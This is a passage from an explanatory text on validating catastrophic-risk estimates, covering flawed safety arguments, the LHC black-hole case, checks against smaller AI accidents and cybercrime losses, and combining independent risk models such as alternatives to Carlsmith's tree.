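Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster, P(X), must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flawed safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Anyone who calls the collider safe by this standard has to justify that figure or argue that a flaw is less likely than 1 in 10,000.

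The same test works for a tree. Someone who thinks a tree is 90% likely to be sound, and uses it to claim a total risk below 1%, must believe that the risk is below 10% if the tree is wrong. That belief needs its own support, perhaps from estimates that people made before they saw the tree.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. If their method has only a 10% chance of being right, the estimate in their example still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million. Doubting the method therefore weakens the conclusion only to a limited extent, although the calculation starts from a figure of one in a million that itself rests on two guessed probabilities.

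### Validation without a disaster

Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risk models are hard to validate because an analyst cannot show that a model is accurate without the outcomes that people build it to avoid. Analysts can still partially check a model in several ways.

Experiments can test some of the steps, as in the studies of how much AI helps novices. But confirming some steps doesn't remove errors in the others. If tests confirm three of seven phases, and the true probability of each of the other four is 1.3 times its estimate, the product is still too low by a factor of almost three. An end-to-end test shows the combined effect of such errors, as it did with the sevenfold gap, but it is only as informative as it is realistic.

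Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model's predictions about smaller, more common disasters. Suppose a model gives a 1% annual chance of an AI accident that costs over $1 billion, and assumes that accidents become ten times as frequent with each tenfold drop in cost. It then predicts an average of one accident a year costing over $10 million. The chance of having none in five years would be only 0.7%, so if that happened, either the 1% or the assumed relationship would probably be wrong. A match would be weaker evidence for the model than a mismatch would be against it, because the largest accidents may have different causes from the small ones.

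Analysts can also test a model against past losses, but Jackson and colleagues point out that records of damage vary widely. For cybercrime, for example, Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 and an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that predicted $100 billion would give about six times the first figure and a fifth of the second.

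The calculations can be checked without data on outcomes. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove many errors, and it would probably have caught the mistake in the spacecraft re-entry study. They also recommend having one team make an objective assessment while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with repeated rounds of criticism.

Jackson and colleagues suggest another check, which is to test whether the ranking of a model's most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent, though the experts could still all share the same mistake.

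Comparing several models tests their structure as well as their numbers. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with a better track record, but no model of an unprecedented catastrophe has a track record. Jackson and colleagues still see value in the comparison, because differences between the models' results show which structural assumptions matter most. Models that give different estimates of a risk may also show that the same safeguard reduces it most.

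Agreement between models is the strongest evidence when the models are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. The first was that any black holes would decay quickly. The second was that any that didn't decay would keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones in nature. The third, in case both of these failed, was that the survival of old, dense stars rules out black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly.

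The formula shows how much a second argument can help. Suppose another team builds a different tree for Carlsmith's top event that also gives 5.1% and has an 80% chance of being sound. If flaws in the two trees are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 4%. If the risk is 5.1% when at least one tree is sound and 20% when neither is, the overall estimate is 0.96 × 5.1% + 0.04 × 20% = 5.7%, down from 8.1% with one tree. If both teams used the same experts and assumptions, the same flaws could make both trees unsound, and the estimate would stay close to 8.1%.
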